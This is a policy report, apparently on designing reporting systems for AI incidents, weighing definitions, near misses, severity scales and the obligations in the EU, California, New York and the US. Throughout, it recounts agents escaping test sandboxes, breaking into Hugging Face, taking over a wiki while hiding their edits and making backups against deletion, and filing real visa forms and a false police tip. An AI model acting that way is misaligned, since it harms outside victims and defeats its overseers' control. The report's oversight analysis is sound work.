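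The reasoning is that a computer system or its data is the target of an ordinary cyber incident, whereas the AI system is the source of a control incident. Someone who plants a prompt injection is attacking the agent, and existing cybersecurity procedures deal with attacks. According to a lawyers' note in the National Law Review, the test is whether the agent itself departed from its mandate. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST may organise its wider guidance along similar lines, with one part on cyber incidents involving AI and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

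The exclusion also makes the numbers easier to interpret. Without it, a wave of attacks by one criminal group would swamp a central body's count of the times agents exceed their limits unprompted.

But a company whose records an agent has deleted does not much care who gave the order. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive at the security company Mitiga, calls the exclusion a blind spot. The author has an interest in the matter, but the complaint is fair for any system meant to collect reports from victims. A victim often cannot tell an agent hijacked by prompt injection from one acting on its own. Hugging Face did not know at first whose agent had broken in or why.

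The definition also leaves some cases unclear. In May, OpenAI's agents escaped partly by following notes that other agents had left. The notes were not directions from the operator, and the agents that wrote them are hard to call adversaries, so on a literal reading the escape still counts as "uninstructed". It is also unclear how to classify an agent that obeys an injected command and then goes well beyond it.

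A reporting form can avoid most of this by accepting every such event and asking whether anybody outside directed the agent, with "don't know" as an allowed answer. Analysts can then count the attacks separately.

### Five cases under the four definitions

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, disclosed two cases in October 2026 that did almost no damage and are hard to classify.

*The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a test in which a model had to fill in a practice copy of a US government form. The practice copy failed to load, so the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted it. The department counted 20 visa applications, all incomplete, and processed none of them. Anthropic's report did not identify the agency that received the practice form, as PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications.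 Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) points out, so it is likely but not certain that the two accounts describe the same incident.

In the other case, the model Claude Haiku 4.5 came across a real web page asking for tips about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and submitted one. NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police* quotes the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." The model left the name and contact fields blank. A spam filter caught the tip before any detective saw it, and Anthropic did not notice the submission for more than two months.

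The table also includes the Hugging Face intrusion, the German wiki and a generic case in which a user tricks a chatbot into giving harmful help but nobody has yet been harmed. Except for the Californian verdict on Hugging Face, the entries are judgements based on the wording.

| Event | OECD | EU | California and New York | US agencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face intrusion | Covered: "development", "harm to property" | Unclear: was the harm to property "serious"? | Not covered: no "death or bodily injury" | Covered: "uninstructed", "security measures" |
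| German wiki takeover | Unclear: "harm to … communities" | Unclear: little sign of "serious harm" | Unclear: "deceptive techniques", but perhaps no "catastrophic risk" | Covered: agents got around controls |
| Visa applications | Not covered: no listed harm | Not covered: no listed harm | Not covered: no injury, no deception of the developer | Covered: outside "the intended task scope" |
| False homicide tip | Not covered: no listed harm | Not covered: no listed harm | Not covered: no injury, no deception of the developer | Unclear: was it "significant"? |
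| Tricked chatbot, no harm yet | Not covered until it "leads to" harm | Not covered until it "leads to" serious harm | Not covered: no harm | Not covered: directed by an "adversarial source" |

The OECD entry for Hugging Face rests on the assumption that running code on a company's servers and copying its private files harms the company's property. That seems reasonable, and the intellectual property clause might also apply. The agencies' definition fits the incident more easily because nobody had directed the agents to leave the test.

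Whether the wiki is reportable depends largely on how one reads California's clause on deception. The agents' concealment fits the first half of the clause well. It is a matter of opinion whether a message board for cheating in tests materially increased the risk of a catastrophe, as the second half requires, and OpenAI is the first to judge that.

Hoefer thinks the visa case closely resembles a control incident, since the model left a practice environment for a live government service. The false tip is less clearly one, because Anthropic sometimes gives models internet access in tests on purpose, so reaching the police website broke no barrier. Anthropic says the model appeared to be producing example content rather than trying to mislead anyone. An "implicit" rule against sending invented evidence to the police surely existed, so the main doubt is whether the word "significant" applies.

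The tip also shows the difference between two kinds of near miss. It was a near miss in the ordinary sense, because a stranger's spam filter prevented a possible harm. The agencies define a control near miss as an event that presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of a control incident. That covers an agent that almost got past its limits, and would include an OpenAI agent's failed attempt to reach the internet on 8 May. It does not cover an agent that got past its limits and almost hurt somebody, because the control incident has already happened. A central body concerned with harm as well as control needs to ask about both kinds.

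Almost no reporting scheme covers the tricked chatbot until someone gets hurt, but such cases can be handled elsewhere. Hoefer notes that jailbreaks, meaning tricks that get a model past its safeguards, fall within the remit of the Super Intelligence Force, the White House's new task force on AI. Leading developers also share jailbreaks with one another.

### The dispute over near misses

The Frontier Model Forum sets out the industry's position in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published in May, two months before the Hugging Face break-in. The Forum would limit formal reports to events above a defined threshold and leave near misses and precursors to voluntary sharing. It argues that broad definitions produce so many reports that the serious ones get lost, and it fears that companies will share less with one another if anything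 they share might count as a reportable event.

The Forum's members, who include OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a voluntary information-sharing agreement in March 2025. The Forum says that information shared in the first year led to concrete safety improvements, but it gives no examples.

Some advocates of reporting have proposed the same division. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025) describes a proposal from the Future Society, a non-profit, for a national database. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Reporting near misses and operational failures would be voluntary.

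GovAI disagrees. It wants compulsory reporting to include near misses, and it wants independent investigators to examine the serious ones. Dixon and Frase of Georgetown's CSET, who propose a mandatory regime, count near misses as incidents. Sidhu and colleagues point out that mature high-risk industries routinely collect near misses, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. One criterion for judging reporting systems in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) is whether they explicitly cover near misses, hazardous situations or precursors of major risks.

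Hoefer gives the usual argument for reporting near misses, which is that they can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, while an accident reveals what failed once. OpenAI's experience suggests another argument. A company can share only what its own staff have put together, which in OpenAI's case did not include the message board. A duty to report near misses would oblige companies to collect them internally first, so it might be worth having even if the central body never read the reports.

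The objection about volume is serious. NIST, NSA and CISA tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations", and agents will fail at this even more often than they succeed. To use invented numbers, if a developer runs a million agent tasks a month and one in a thousand tries a blocked address, a duty to report every attempt would produce a thousand reports a month from that company alone, nearly all of them the same. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, warned in the Bloomberg Government article that sweeping disclosure duties can burden companies without producing useful information. He would rather focus on critical incidents involving specific capabilities.

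The other objection, which Hoefer and Thierer both raise, is the fear of lawsuits. Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society answers that reporting reduces a company's legal risk because it documents the company's due diligence. That holds for a company that reports a weakness and fixes it, but if a company reports a weakness and then has an accident caused by it, the report shows that the company knew about the weakness.

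California's attorney general is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face attacks, according to Wiblin in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*. The attacks were too small to report under the state's safety law, so companies can apparently be sued over events they don't have to report, which will not reassure their lawyers.

California may soon widen its rule. The governor's recommendations of 18 November include more safety incident reporting, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), though Wiblin notes that none of them is law yet. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says the state must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and decide how to triage that information.

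The two sides could agree on more in practice than in principle, because near misses differ in what stopped them. A monthly tally is enough when a control that the developer built for the purpose stopped the agent, but the developer should write a full report when luck stopped it, since nothing would prevent a repeat. The visa applications failed because the model had left them incomplete, and the false tip failed because the police website's spam filter caught it, neither of which Anthropic had arranged. This rule would keep most of the thousand identical reports out of the queue while bringing in the cases people can learn most from.

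### A severity scale

The American agencies ask developers to set up "severity scoring" for control incidents and near misses but list severity scores among the areas for future work, so designers have to write their own scale for now.

A scale based only on harm would give the agents' first escape to the internet, on 26 May, a score of zero. Scoring the loss of control and its effect separately seems better. The levels below are an illustration, not an existing standard.

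| Score | Loss of control | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | A hazard exists but no agent has acted on it | None |
| 1 | An agent tried to exceed its limits and a control stopped it | A nuisance that is cheap to undo |
| 2 | An agent got past a control but stayed within the operator's own systems | An outside party lost confidential data or had to repair its systems |
| 3 | An agent acted on people or systems outside | Serious injury, or serious disruption of an essential service |
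| 4 | An agent acted outside and also hid it, or carried on after someone tried to stop it | Deaths, or major damage that nobody can reverse |

The failed attempt of 8 May would score 1 for control and 0 for effect. The visa applications would score 3 and 0, or 3 and 1 if State Department staff had to spend time on them. The Hugging Face break-in scores at least 3 and 2. The wiki takeover scores 4 for control, because the agents hid what they were doing and made backups when the moderator started deleting pages, and 1 for effect. It did less damage than the Hugging Face break-in but may be more worrying.

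A designer could then make reporting compulsory for events with a control score of at least 3 or an effect score of at least 2, and voluntary for all other events. Under this rule, all four real cases in the table of definitions would have to be reported.

Companies should not be the only ones to score their own events. Anthropic wrote that its October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The Super Intelligence Force described them as "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". Both descriptions are defensible, but a database that held only the company's score would not record the disagreement. The reporter can give a provisional score and the central body can revise it later. Provisional scoring also addresses the Frontier Model Forum's sensible concern that reports become unreliable if the timetable is set as though companies had already finished analysing the cause.

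### Counting one failure across many runs

Sidhu and colleagues list how to count incidents as an open problem. Nobody has settled whether a recurring failure, or one model harming people in many separate deployments, counts as one incident or many.

The visa case could be counted as 20 incidents, one per application, or as two, one per batch. It could also be counted as one, since there was arguably a single failure, in which a model substituted a live website for a broken practice one. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* reports one application in May 2026 and 19 in August, but PJ Media puts the 19 in August 2025, which would move most of the applications into a different year.

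Disagreements of this kind affect the overall figures. According to the TechRadar piece, four developers disclosed roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised actions between July and October 2026, but its author puts the true number at more than 80 by his own count. He may have found events that the companies left out, counted some of their single events as several, or both.

The official definitions allow events to be grouped. The OECD includes a "series of events" and the American agencies refer to "one or more" agents, but neither text has a rule for when a series ends. One workable rule is to open a single record for each cause and enter three counts in it:

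- the number of runs in which the failure occurred, including those where it did no harm
- the number of outside people or organisations affected
- the number of individual actions, such as forms or edits

The record closes when the developer has fixed the cause and checked the fix. If the failure comes back, it gets a new record linked to the old one, because failed repairs are worth knowing about. Under this rule, the wiki takeover is one record with more than 15,000 actions. If a single wrong setting had let models into three companies' systems during tests, that would also be one record, with three organisations affected.

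The number of failed runs matters most for estimating risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a developer runs a test 10,000 times and the agent goes to the live website in 40 of them, a failure rate of 0.4%. If the developer reports "one incident" because all 40 failures had the same cause, an analyst who divides that by 10,000 will get 0.01%, which is 40 times too low. Counting by cause is still right for someone deciding what to repair.

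### Behaviours that are always reportable

Severity scores need judgement, and judgement is slow and easy to bend. A short list of behaviours that staff must report whatever the consequences would take some of the pressure off. The existing definitions and proposals suggest several:

- An agent reaches a network, account or system that its operator had not opened to it.
- An agent gets past an outside organisation's security. OpenAI itself asked California in August to require monitoring for this during training and evaluation, as Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports. Its wording covers conduct that could also compromise the outsider's confidential information, which would probably leave out the wiki, a public site that anyone can edit.
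- An agent hides its actions from monitoring or interferes with the monitor. California's definition already includes deception of the developer, but a reporting list should drop the need to show a greater risk of catastrophe. A federal bill that CNA describes would require companies to report attempts to evade human oversight.
- An agent copies a model's weights, or runs a model where nobody can monitor it. The American agencies tell operators to pay particular attention to both.
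- Agents communicate through a channel that nobody set up for them.
- An agent sends, files, publishes or buys something in the real world that its task did not call for.

The last item needs a lower limit. Bloomberg Government mentions an agent that bought eggs when its user had only asked it to check prices. The agencies include unauthorised financial transactions among their examples of control incidents, and presumably rely on the word "significant" to exclude small purchases like this one. A minimum sum of money would be clearer. Forms and messages could be reportable only if they went to a public authority or an emergency service.

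The list also needs an exception for tests designed to produce the behaviour, like the one in California's clause on deception. The exception should cover only the targets that the testers declared in advance. For example, it should not cover an agent in ExploitGym that hacks the package server next to the practice software its testers asked it to attack.

The list of reportable events should be worded plainly enough for an on-call engineer to apply it without a lawyer's help. Automated monitoring will not catch every event on the list. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

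### How a bad threshold shows up in the reports

If the reporting threshold is too high, few reports arrive, and this can easily be mistaken for safety. The clearest sign of the problem is that the central body keeps learning of serious events from newspapers, victims or researchers, as happened throughout 2026 even though several jurisdictions already had reporting duties. A voluntary channel provides a useful comparison. If it receives many reports of escapes while the compulsory channel receives few, the threshold is probably too high. If both receive few reports, fear or poor detection is the more likely explanation.

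Companies searching their own records face the same problem. Anthropic first searched old test transcripts for events as severe as the cyber incidents it had reported in the summer, and found none. It then broadened the search to less severe cases, the category in which it placed the form submissions. If it had kept the original threshold, it could have truthfully reported finding nothing.

A vague threshold leads to inconsistent reporting. The Frontier Model Forum warns that each company will interpret open-ended criteria in its own way, which makes their reports hard to compare. For example, one company might report ten times as many events per million runs as a rival with similar models and tests. Companies may also file reports as a precaution while arguing that the events did not qualify. OpenAI did something close to this with the wiki, which it reported to the European Commission despite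 saying it was not a security incident.

If the threshold is too broad, the backlog grows, most reports score 0 or 1, and a smaller share of them leads to action. The usual remedy is to move common, well-understood events to a monthly tally rather than stop collecting them.

Numbers alone won't always distinguish these faults from real differences between companies. A direct check is to send every developer the same dozen written cases once a year, ask which they would report, and publish the agreed answers as guidance. The five cases above would make a reasonable start, though developers would probably disagree about the false homicide tip. When the answers lead to a change in wording, the central body should classify a sample of old reports under both versions, so that a rise in the count caused by the new wording is not mistaken for a rise in incidents.

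## Fitting the system to the reporting duties and channels that exist

A new reporting system has to work alongside rules that already bind the companies expected to report to it. In December 2026, a large developer whose agent escapes may owe a report to regulators in the EU and California. From January 2027 it may owe one in New York too, and the White House has told it to disclose incidents immediately. Several voluntary channels are also open or being set up. The table shows who reports through each duty or channel, how fast, and the consequences of not reporting. The entries for the European and state duties are taken directly from the laws.

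| Channel | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Who may see the report | What follows silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | The system's provider | Authority in the country where it happened | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruption | National authorities and the Commission | Penalties under national law |
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | The model's provider | The Commission's AI Office | "Without undue delay" | The Commission, and national authorities where relevant | Fine of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |
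| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in danger | State officials, who can pass it to other governments | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers | DIGIT, a new state office | 72 hours | State officials | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million |
| Super Intelligence Force | AI developers | The Force; process still unpublished | "Immediately" | Unstated | Unstated |
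| NIST, NSA and CISA | Anyone training or testing agents | The three agencies | None | The agencies | Nothing |
| Shared AI Findings Exchange (draft) | Participating organisations | The exchange | "Timely" notice to those affected | The exchange and affected parties | Nothing |

### Two duties in Europe

The EU AI Act has separate reporting rules for systems and for models. A high-risk system is one sold for a sensitive use on the Act's list, such as screening job applicants. Article 73 requires its provider to notify the authority in the country where a serious incident occurred, once the provider has established that the system probably caused the harm. Employers and hospitals that use such systems must alert the provider to serious incidents. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing most high-risk rules, until December 2027 at the latest for many systems, so designers need to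 check which duties apply before relying on this channel. The channel would also receive few reports of escapes, because an agent in a hacking test is seldom a high-risk product.

The duty on models matters more for frontier developers. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office, along with possible corrective measures. The Act doesn't set a deadline in days, but a voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI signed in 2025 and Meta declined to sign, does. After becoming aware of an incident, signatories have two days to report the most serious disruptions of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, and 15 days for most other serious harm.

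The Code also covers near misses. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) points out that they appear three times in the Code but nowhere in the Act. Signatories must consider near misses when they identify risks, and must reassess their safety framework or update their report on a model if near misses suggest that the risk has become unacceptable. They therefore have to keep a record of near misses, though they need not send it to anyone. If a central body asked for that record, it ought to exist already.

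Hennis, whose firm sells training on the Act, doubts that the wiki takeover met the legal definition of a serious incident. He suggests that OpenAI filed anyway because it had just told the public that its disclosure practices needed to expand, and a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad. If he is right, OpenAI filed more because of September's press coverage than because of Article 55, and the Commission should not expect the same from a company without such coverage. The filing date is still undisclosed, so outsiders cannot judge whether OpenAI reported without undue delay.

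The Commission gained the power to fine providers of these models on 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the break-in at Hugging Face. How it treats a late report is still unknown.

### California and New York

California law requires frontier developers to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident puts people in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and from 2027 the office must publish an anonymised yearly summary.

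Two less noticed provisions are useful to someone designing a reporting system. The office must accept reports from members of the public as well as from companies, so an engineer could in principle report through the same channel as her employer. The office may also accept a report filed under an equivalent federal rule in place of a state one, so the federal government could save companies from having to report twice.

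New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and shortens the deadline to 72 hours. It creates an office called DIGIT to monitor incidents and enforce the law. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, call the law an important step but object that its coverage depends on the money and computing power spent on training. Those measures reveal little about the risk from an agent that is built on a smaller model and has access to somebody's bank account.

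Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, pose another problem. The developer of such a model usually cannot see what happens on other people's machines, and so has nothing to report. In June 2026 researchers at the University of Toronto showed that such models could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. If a criminal had released it, it is not clear that either state's law would have required anyone to report it. Matias and Zhang would extend reporting to everyone in the chain between the developer and the user. That makes sense for large deployers, but a duty on every small business that runs an agent would be hard to enforce, and an easy voluntary form might bring in more reports.

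More states may require AI companies to report incidents. Utah legislator Doug Fiefia plans to reintroduce a bill that would do so and would protect employees who disclose problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). In *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) expect that states may move faster than Congress after the November elections.

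### The White House's demand

President Trump unveiled the Super Intelligence Force in early October 2026, headed by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On 9 October, after Anthropic disclosed its model's visa applications, the Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and repair any harm, calling this a national security duty rather than a voluntary step. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, quotes a sterner statement: "A failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated." UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents* notes that there was no information on how compliance would be checked or what sanctions might apply.

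Gold (2026) reported in *White House's AI task force gets to work* that the task force had adopted its charter by 15 October. At its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, to design a process for labs to report breaches and other incidents. A 120-day period that began with that meeting would end in mid-February 2027.

Michael had not finished the national standards for reporting safety incidents by the start of December. On 12 November he told the Force about progress on them, according to CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks*. IBTimes UK's *Trump Called AI Safety a 'Hoax'* reported that the administration had announced no mandatory requirement. For now, developers face a demand to report incidents but have no form, no address to send reports to and no definition of an incident. The Force is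 advisory, but it includes the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, whose agency can act against companies under existing law, so a prudent company would not ignore it.

The same November meeting also produced an offer of leniency, but accounts of it differ. Shorouk News' *توصية أمريكية لشركات الذكاء الاصطناعي على الإبلاغ عن حوادث الأمن السيبراني*, an Arabic report that cites Bloomberg, describes a request that agencies limit liability for 12 months so that AI companies will report serious incidents. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief for companies whose defences were overwhelmed by an AI-driven attack. By Geller's account, the policy would help Hugging Face but not OpenAI.

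The administration's agreement with the companies does not fill the gap. Trump signed it with the leaders of the main AI companies at the end of September and called it morally binding. It commits them to internal controls, outside auditors and an independent committee to oversee the teams running those controls, according to iDNES.cz (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists the dates that officials and six of the signatories agreed on 3 December. By 31 December the companies are to form internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for keeping models out of systems they should not enter. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to hold the board committee's first meeting.

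None of those dates concerns incident reports. The auditors could still be valuable to a reporting system, because they are outsiders who will be able to compare a company's internal logs with the reports it has filed. Their terms should include that comparison.

### Voluntary channels

The day after the Force's first meeting, NIST, NSA and CISA published the guidance that defines a control incident. According to ExecutiveGov, it lists ten voluntary practices in five phases, from preparation to reporting, and one of them is to notify the government. Hoefer adds that it asks developers to preserve evidence, keep logs that nobody can alter undetected, and strengthen their controls before returning a system to service. The agencies take reports of near misses as well as incidents, which makes this the broadest official channel in the United States, but it is also the easiest to ignore because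 reporting is voluntary. NIST plans further work on how organisations should share information about AI incidents, but its road map sets no deadlines, as MeriTalk reports.

Legal protection for voluntary sharing is also uncertain. American companies that exchange information about digital threats rely on the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shields some of that activity from lawsuits. In September, Congress passed a temporary extension that was due to expire in early December. Even if Congress renews the law again, it may not cover a developer's account of its own agent misbehaving in a test, because it protects information about threats to computer systems.

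Companies also share information with one another under a Frontier Model Forum agreement. The Future of Life Institute (2025) reports that the agreement covers vulnerabilities that could compromise safety or security, unauthorised access to frontier models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, but found the details of how firms use it unclear. An agent that leaves its sandbox and posts on a German wiki does not clearly fit any of these categories.

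SAFE, an exchange proposed by a working group of the Open Secure AI Alliance, would come closer. The Linux Foundation published the draft for comment on 4 August, a week after the alliance was founded. Nvidia, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Red Hat and Hugging Face itself helped write it, according to InfoCom's *Η Open Secure AI Alliance θέτει το SAFE σε δημόσια διαβούλευση* (2026). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence. The exchange would then warn affected organisations, look for control failures that recur across companies, and publish guidance. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* lists independent governance among the draft's principles, meaning that no single vendor could control the findings.

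The magazine also quotes Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs on why the usual systems for sharing software flaws are a poor fit for agents. When a model uses access it should not have had, there may be no patch to issue and no flaw to assign an identifying number to.

The alliance had more than 120 members by August, but no press report since then indicates that the exchange has opened. A designer should not count on it as a working channel.

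### Bills in Congress

The federal proposal that has advanced furthest is the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's admission. Developers that use more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary at the Department of Commerce. An earlier draft allowed 15 days.

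The bill's definition is much wider than California's. It would require reports of unauthorised access to a model's weights, a model's deception of its developer to subvert controls, and loss of control of a model, even without any injury. On a natural reading, the agents' escape in May was a loss of control, so the bill would probably have required a report before Hugging Face was harmed. The bill would also set up a confidential channel open to the public. But as introduced, it gives the under secretary no power to demand documents and does not protect employees who use the channel.

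The bill's effect on state law is not settled. The original text would have barred states from adding incident-reporting obligations. On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised version that would let stricter state laws stand, but she has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The bill will have to start again if the present Congress does not pass it before ending on 3 January 2027.

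Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) explains that the largest developers would report major safety incidents to the Department of Commerce. Registered outside evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent risk of the kinds the bill lists. The bill would override some state laws on incident reporting.

Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January, while Trump keeps his veto. Crowell & Moring, in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), expects openings for bipartisan legislation but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, sees tentative signs that mandatory incident reporting to Congress could win a supermajority.

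Passing a law may not settle which incidents companies must report. In June, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warned that the phrase "critical safety incident" in an earlier federal framework could cause the same trouble as the 2022 act on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that act, officials still had no settled definition of what companies must report. Federal rules for AI incident reporting could take as long, which is a good reason to start a voluntary channel now.

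### The Hugging Face case and GovAI's remedies

Almost none of these rules and channels were in place on 20 July, when OpenAI determined that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The Force, the agencies' guidance and the SAFE draft did not exist, and New York's law was not in effect. California's law was, but officials there said the event fell below the threshold. That left Europe, which OpenAI notified. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argued that month that the case showed the need for better rules on sharing information.

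The European and state duties in the table all require reports to a public authority, and none requires a developer to tell the company its agent has attacked. Data breach laws may require this in particular cases. SAFE's draft is the only channel in the table that promises to notify affected organisations.

When a reporting deadline runs from discovery, a company that monitors less has longer to report. For example, Anthropic's model submitted a false homicide tip in July, Anthropic noticed it in late September, and the Philadelphia police heard about it in early October. Anthropic would have roughly met even a 15-day deadline. A compulsory form should therefore record the dates of both the event and its discovery, and regulators should ask about long gaps.

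*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, which Zaheed Kara wrote for GovAI in September, argues that existing rules do not reliably make companies report incidents, do not ensure an independent investigation, and do not spread the lessons. Even in Europe, where the report did arrive, the rules require neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing with other developers. The brief makes seven recommendations, and the right-hand column below is a judgement about what each might have changed.

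| GovAI's recommendation | Likely effect in the Hugging Face case |
|---|---|
| Make near misses reportable | Little on 8 May, since nobody noticed the failed attempt; more once alerts started |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | A regulator could have heard of the escapes of May and June before the break-in |
| Require independent investigation of serious events | Investigators would not have had to accept six supervised days and a window that left out May |
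| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Hugging Face might have learnt whose agents they were without waiting for OpenAI to find the credentials |
| Specify which data developers must preserve | The record would not depend on what OpenAI happened to keep |
| Pilot safe harbours for candid, early reports | Hard to say; it might have produced a fuller first statement |
| Require repair plans, check them and share the lessons | Someone could have questioned the decision to resume testing on 7 July |

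Covering internal use looks like the most important change, because without it the other recommendations would not apply until someone outside the company was hurt. The recommendation on repairs looks nearly as important, since OpenAI restarted its tests two days after finding agents in control of the package server.

Two of the recommendations, making near misses reportable and providing a safe harbour, also depend on each other. If legislators adopted the first without the second, they would get more reports, but the reports would contain less information.

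### What public databases add

Public databases include incidents that no law requires anyone to report. The AI Incident Database had recorded roughly 1,600 incidents by July 2026, many of them involving ordinary products from companies far from the frontier of AI development. Anyone can consult it or the OECD monitor without permission from a company or a government. A central body can also use both to check its own intake with little effort. If the press has reported an event at a company that filed nothing, the body should ask why.

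Their weakness is that an event gets in only if an outsider sees its effects and tells a journalist, or an insider leaks it. Usually neither happens when an event stays on a company's own servers, as OpenAI's did before the break-in. Even events in public view can be missed, and the wiki pages went unnoticed on the open web for months.

News coverage also follows public interest, so a trend in press reports of AI behaviour partly reflects newsroom attention. After July, reporters were looking for rogue agents and sources were more willing to talk, so a count based on press reports would have risen even if agents had behaved exactly as before.

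Reports from the public could reduce this dependence on the press, but CSET's 2024 survey of existing efforts found only two organisations actively collecting them. In 2025, Bloomberg Government described calls for a national database from several groups, including the Center for Data Innovation and Stanford's institute for human-centred AI. A government database would also miss incidents the press doesn't cover if its staff filled it from news stories.

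### Running a voluntary channel beside the duties

Slides on NIST's website distinguish information sharing, a continuing exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, a formal one-way notice to an authority. The voluntary channel is a form of information sharing. The danger is that a company will use it as an easier substitute for incident reporting. It might send a confidential account of a serious event to a friendly research body and later tell a regulator that it had informed the government.

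A voluntary report should never satisfy a legal duty to report or stop a legal deadline from running. A company that sends one should state whether it has also filed a compulsory report, and give the reference number if it has. Staff can use the number to avoid counting the event twice, then remove it during de-identification. Any safe harbour for voluntary reports should lapse if the company was legally required to report the event and did not.

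Individual employees need different treatment. An engineer who writes in anonymously cannot fulfill her company's reporting duty and may not know it exists. The central body can tell her which laws might apply without asking her to act on them. It should not routinely pass her report to a regulator, because writing in would then amount to complaining to the regulator, and she would probably not do it. The body should make an exception for imminent danger to life and announce that exception in advance.

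Companies can work out what to report, and to whom, by starting from what happened. The guide below reflects the rules in force in December 2026 and New York's rules that take effect in January 2027. General laws on data breaches and cyberattacks also apply.

| Event | Must file | Should also tell |
|---|---|---|
| An agent breaks into another organisation | The AI Office, if the event is a serious incident under EU law; California and New York, if someone is hurt or killed | The victim, the same day; the Force; NIST, NSA and CISA; the central body |
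| An agent deceives its developer to get round controls, without harm | California within 15 days and New York within 72 hours, if it materially raises catastrophic risk | NIST, NSA and CISA; the central body |
| An agent tries to escape and fails | Usually nobody; signatories of the EU Code keep a record | NIST, NSA and CISA; the central body, in a monthly tally if a planned control worked |
| A high-risk system seriously harms someone in Europe | The national authority within 15 days, or 10 after a death, once the rule applies | The central body |
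| An agent finds an unknown flaw in another company's software | Depends on cybersecurity law | The software's maker, the same day |

A company that is unsure whether an event crosses a legal threshold should file a report and say so. This is easier in Europe than in America because, under the Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

These rules leave a loophole. Legal deadlines start when the company discovers the event, and an employee's anonymous message to an outside body might not count as discovery. A company might therefore prefer that its staff report to a research agency that will never contact it. The central body can close the loophole by turning a credible report into an alert that it sends to every frontier developer at once, describing the failure and asking each to search its logs. The company concerned then has to look, and if it finds the event, its deadline starts.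 Because its rivals received the same alert, the message does not reveal where the report came from. The drawback is that several other companies may search and find nothing, though after 2026 it would be rash to assume that they will.

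## Protecting the people and companies that report

An alert sent to every frontier developer at once hides which company it concerns, but someone at that company must first trust the central body enough to report the incident. Aviation won that trust by keeping reporters' names secret and waiving some of the penalties they would otherwise face. Both are harder in AI. There are so few frontier developers that a report can reveal its source even without a name, and a waiver like the FAA's would not cover the penalties AI engineers fear most.

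### One report's path through ASRS

Accascina, the pilot who criticised the plans for SAFE, once had to report his own mistake. He writes in CircleID that he flew through a corner of the controlled airspace around a busy California airport because another radio call had drowned out part of an instruction. He thought the controller had cleared him to enter, when the controller had told him to remain clear. Nothing serious happened, but another pilot could make the same mistake with an airliner in the way.

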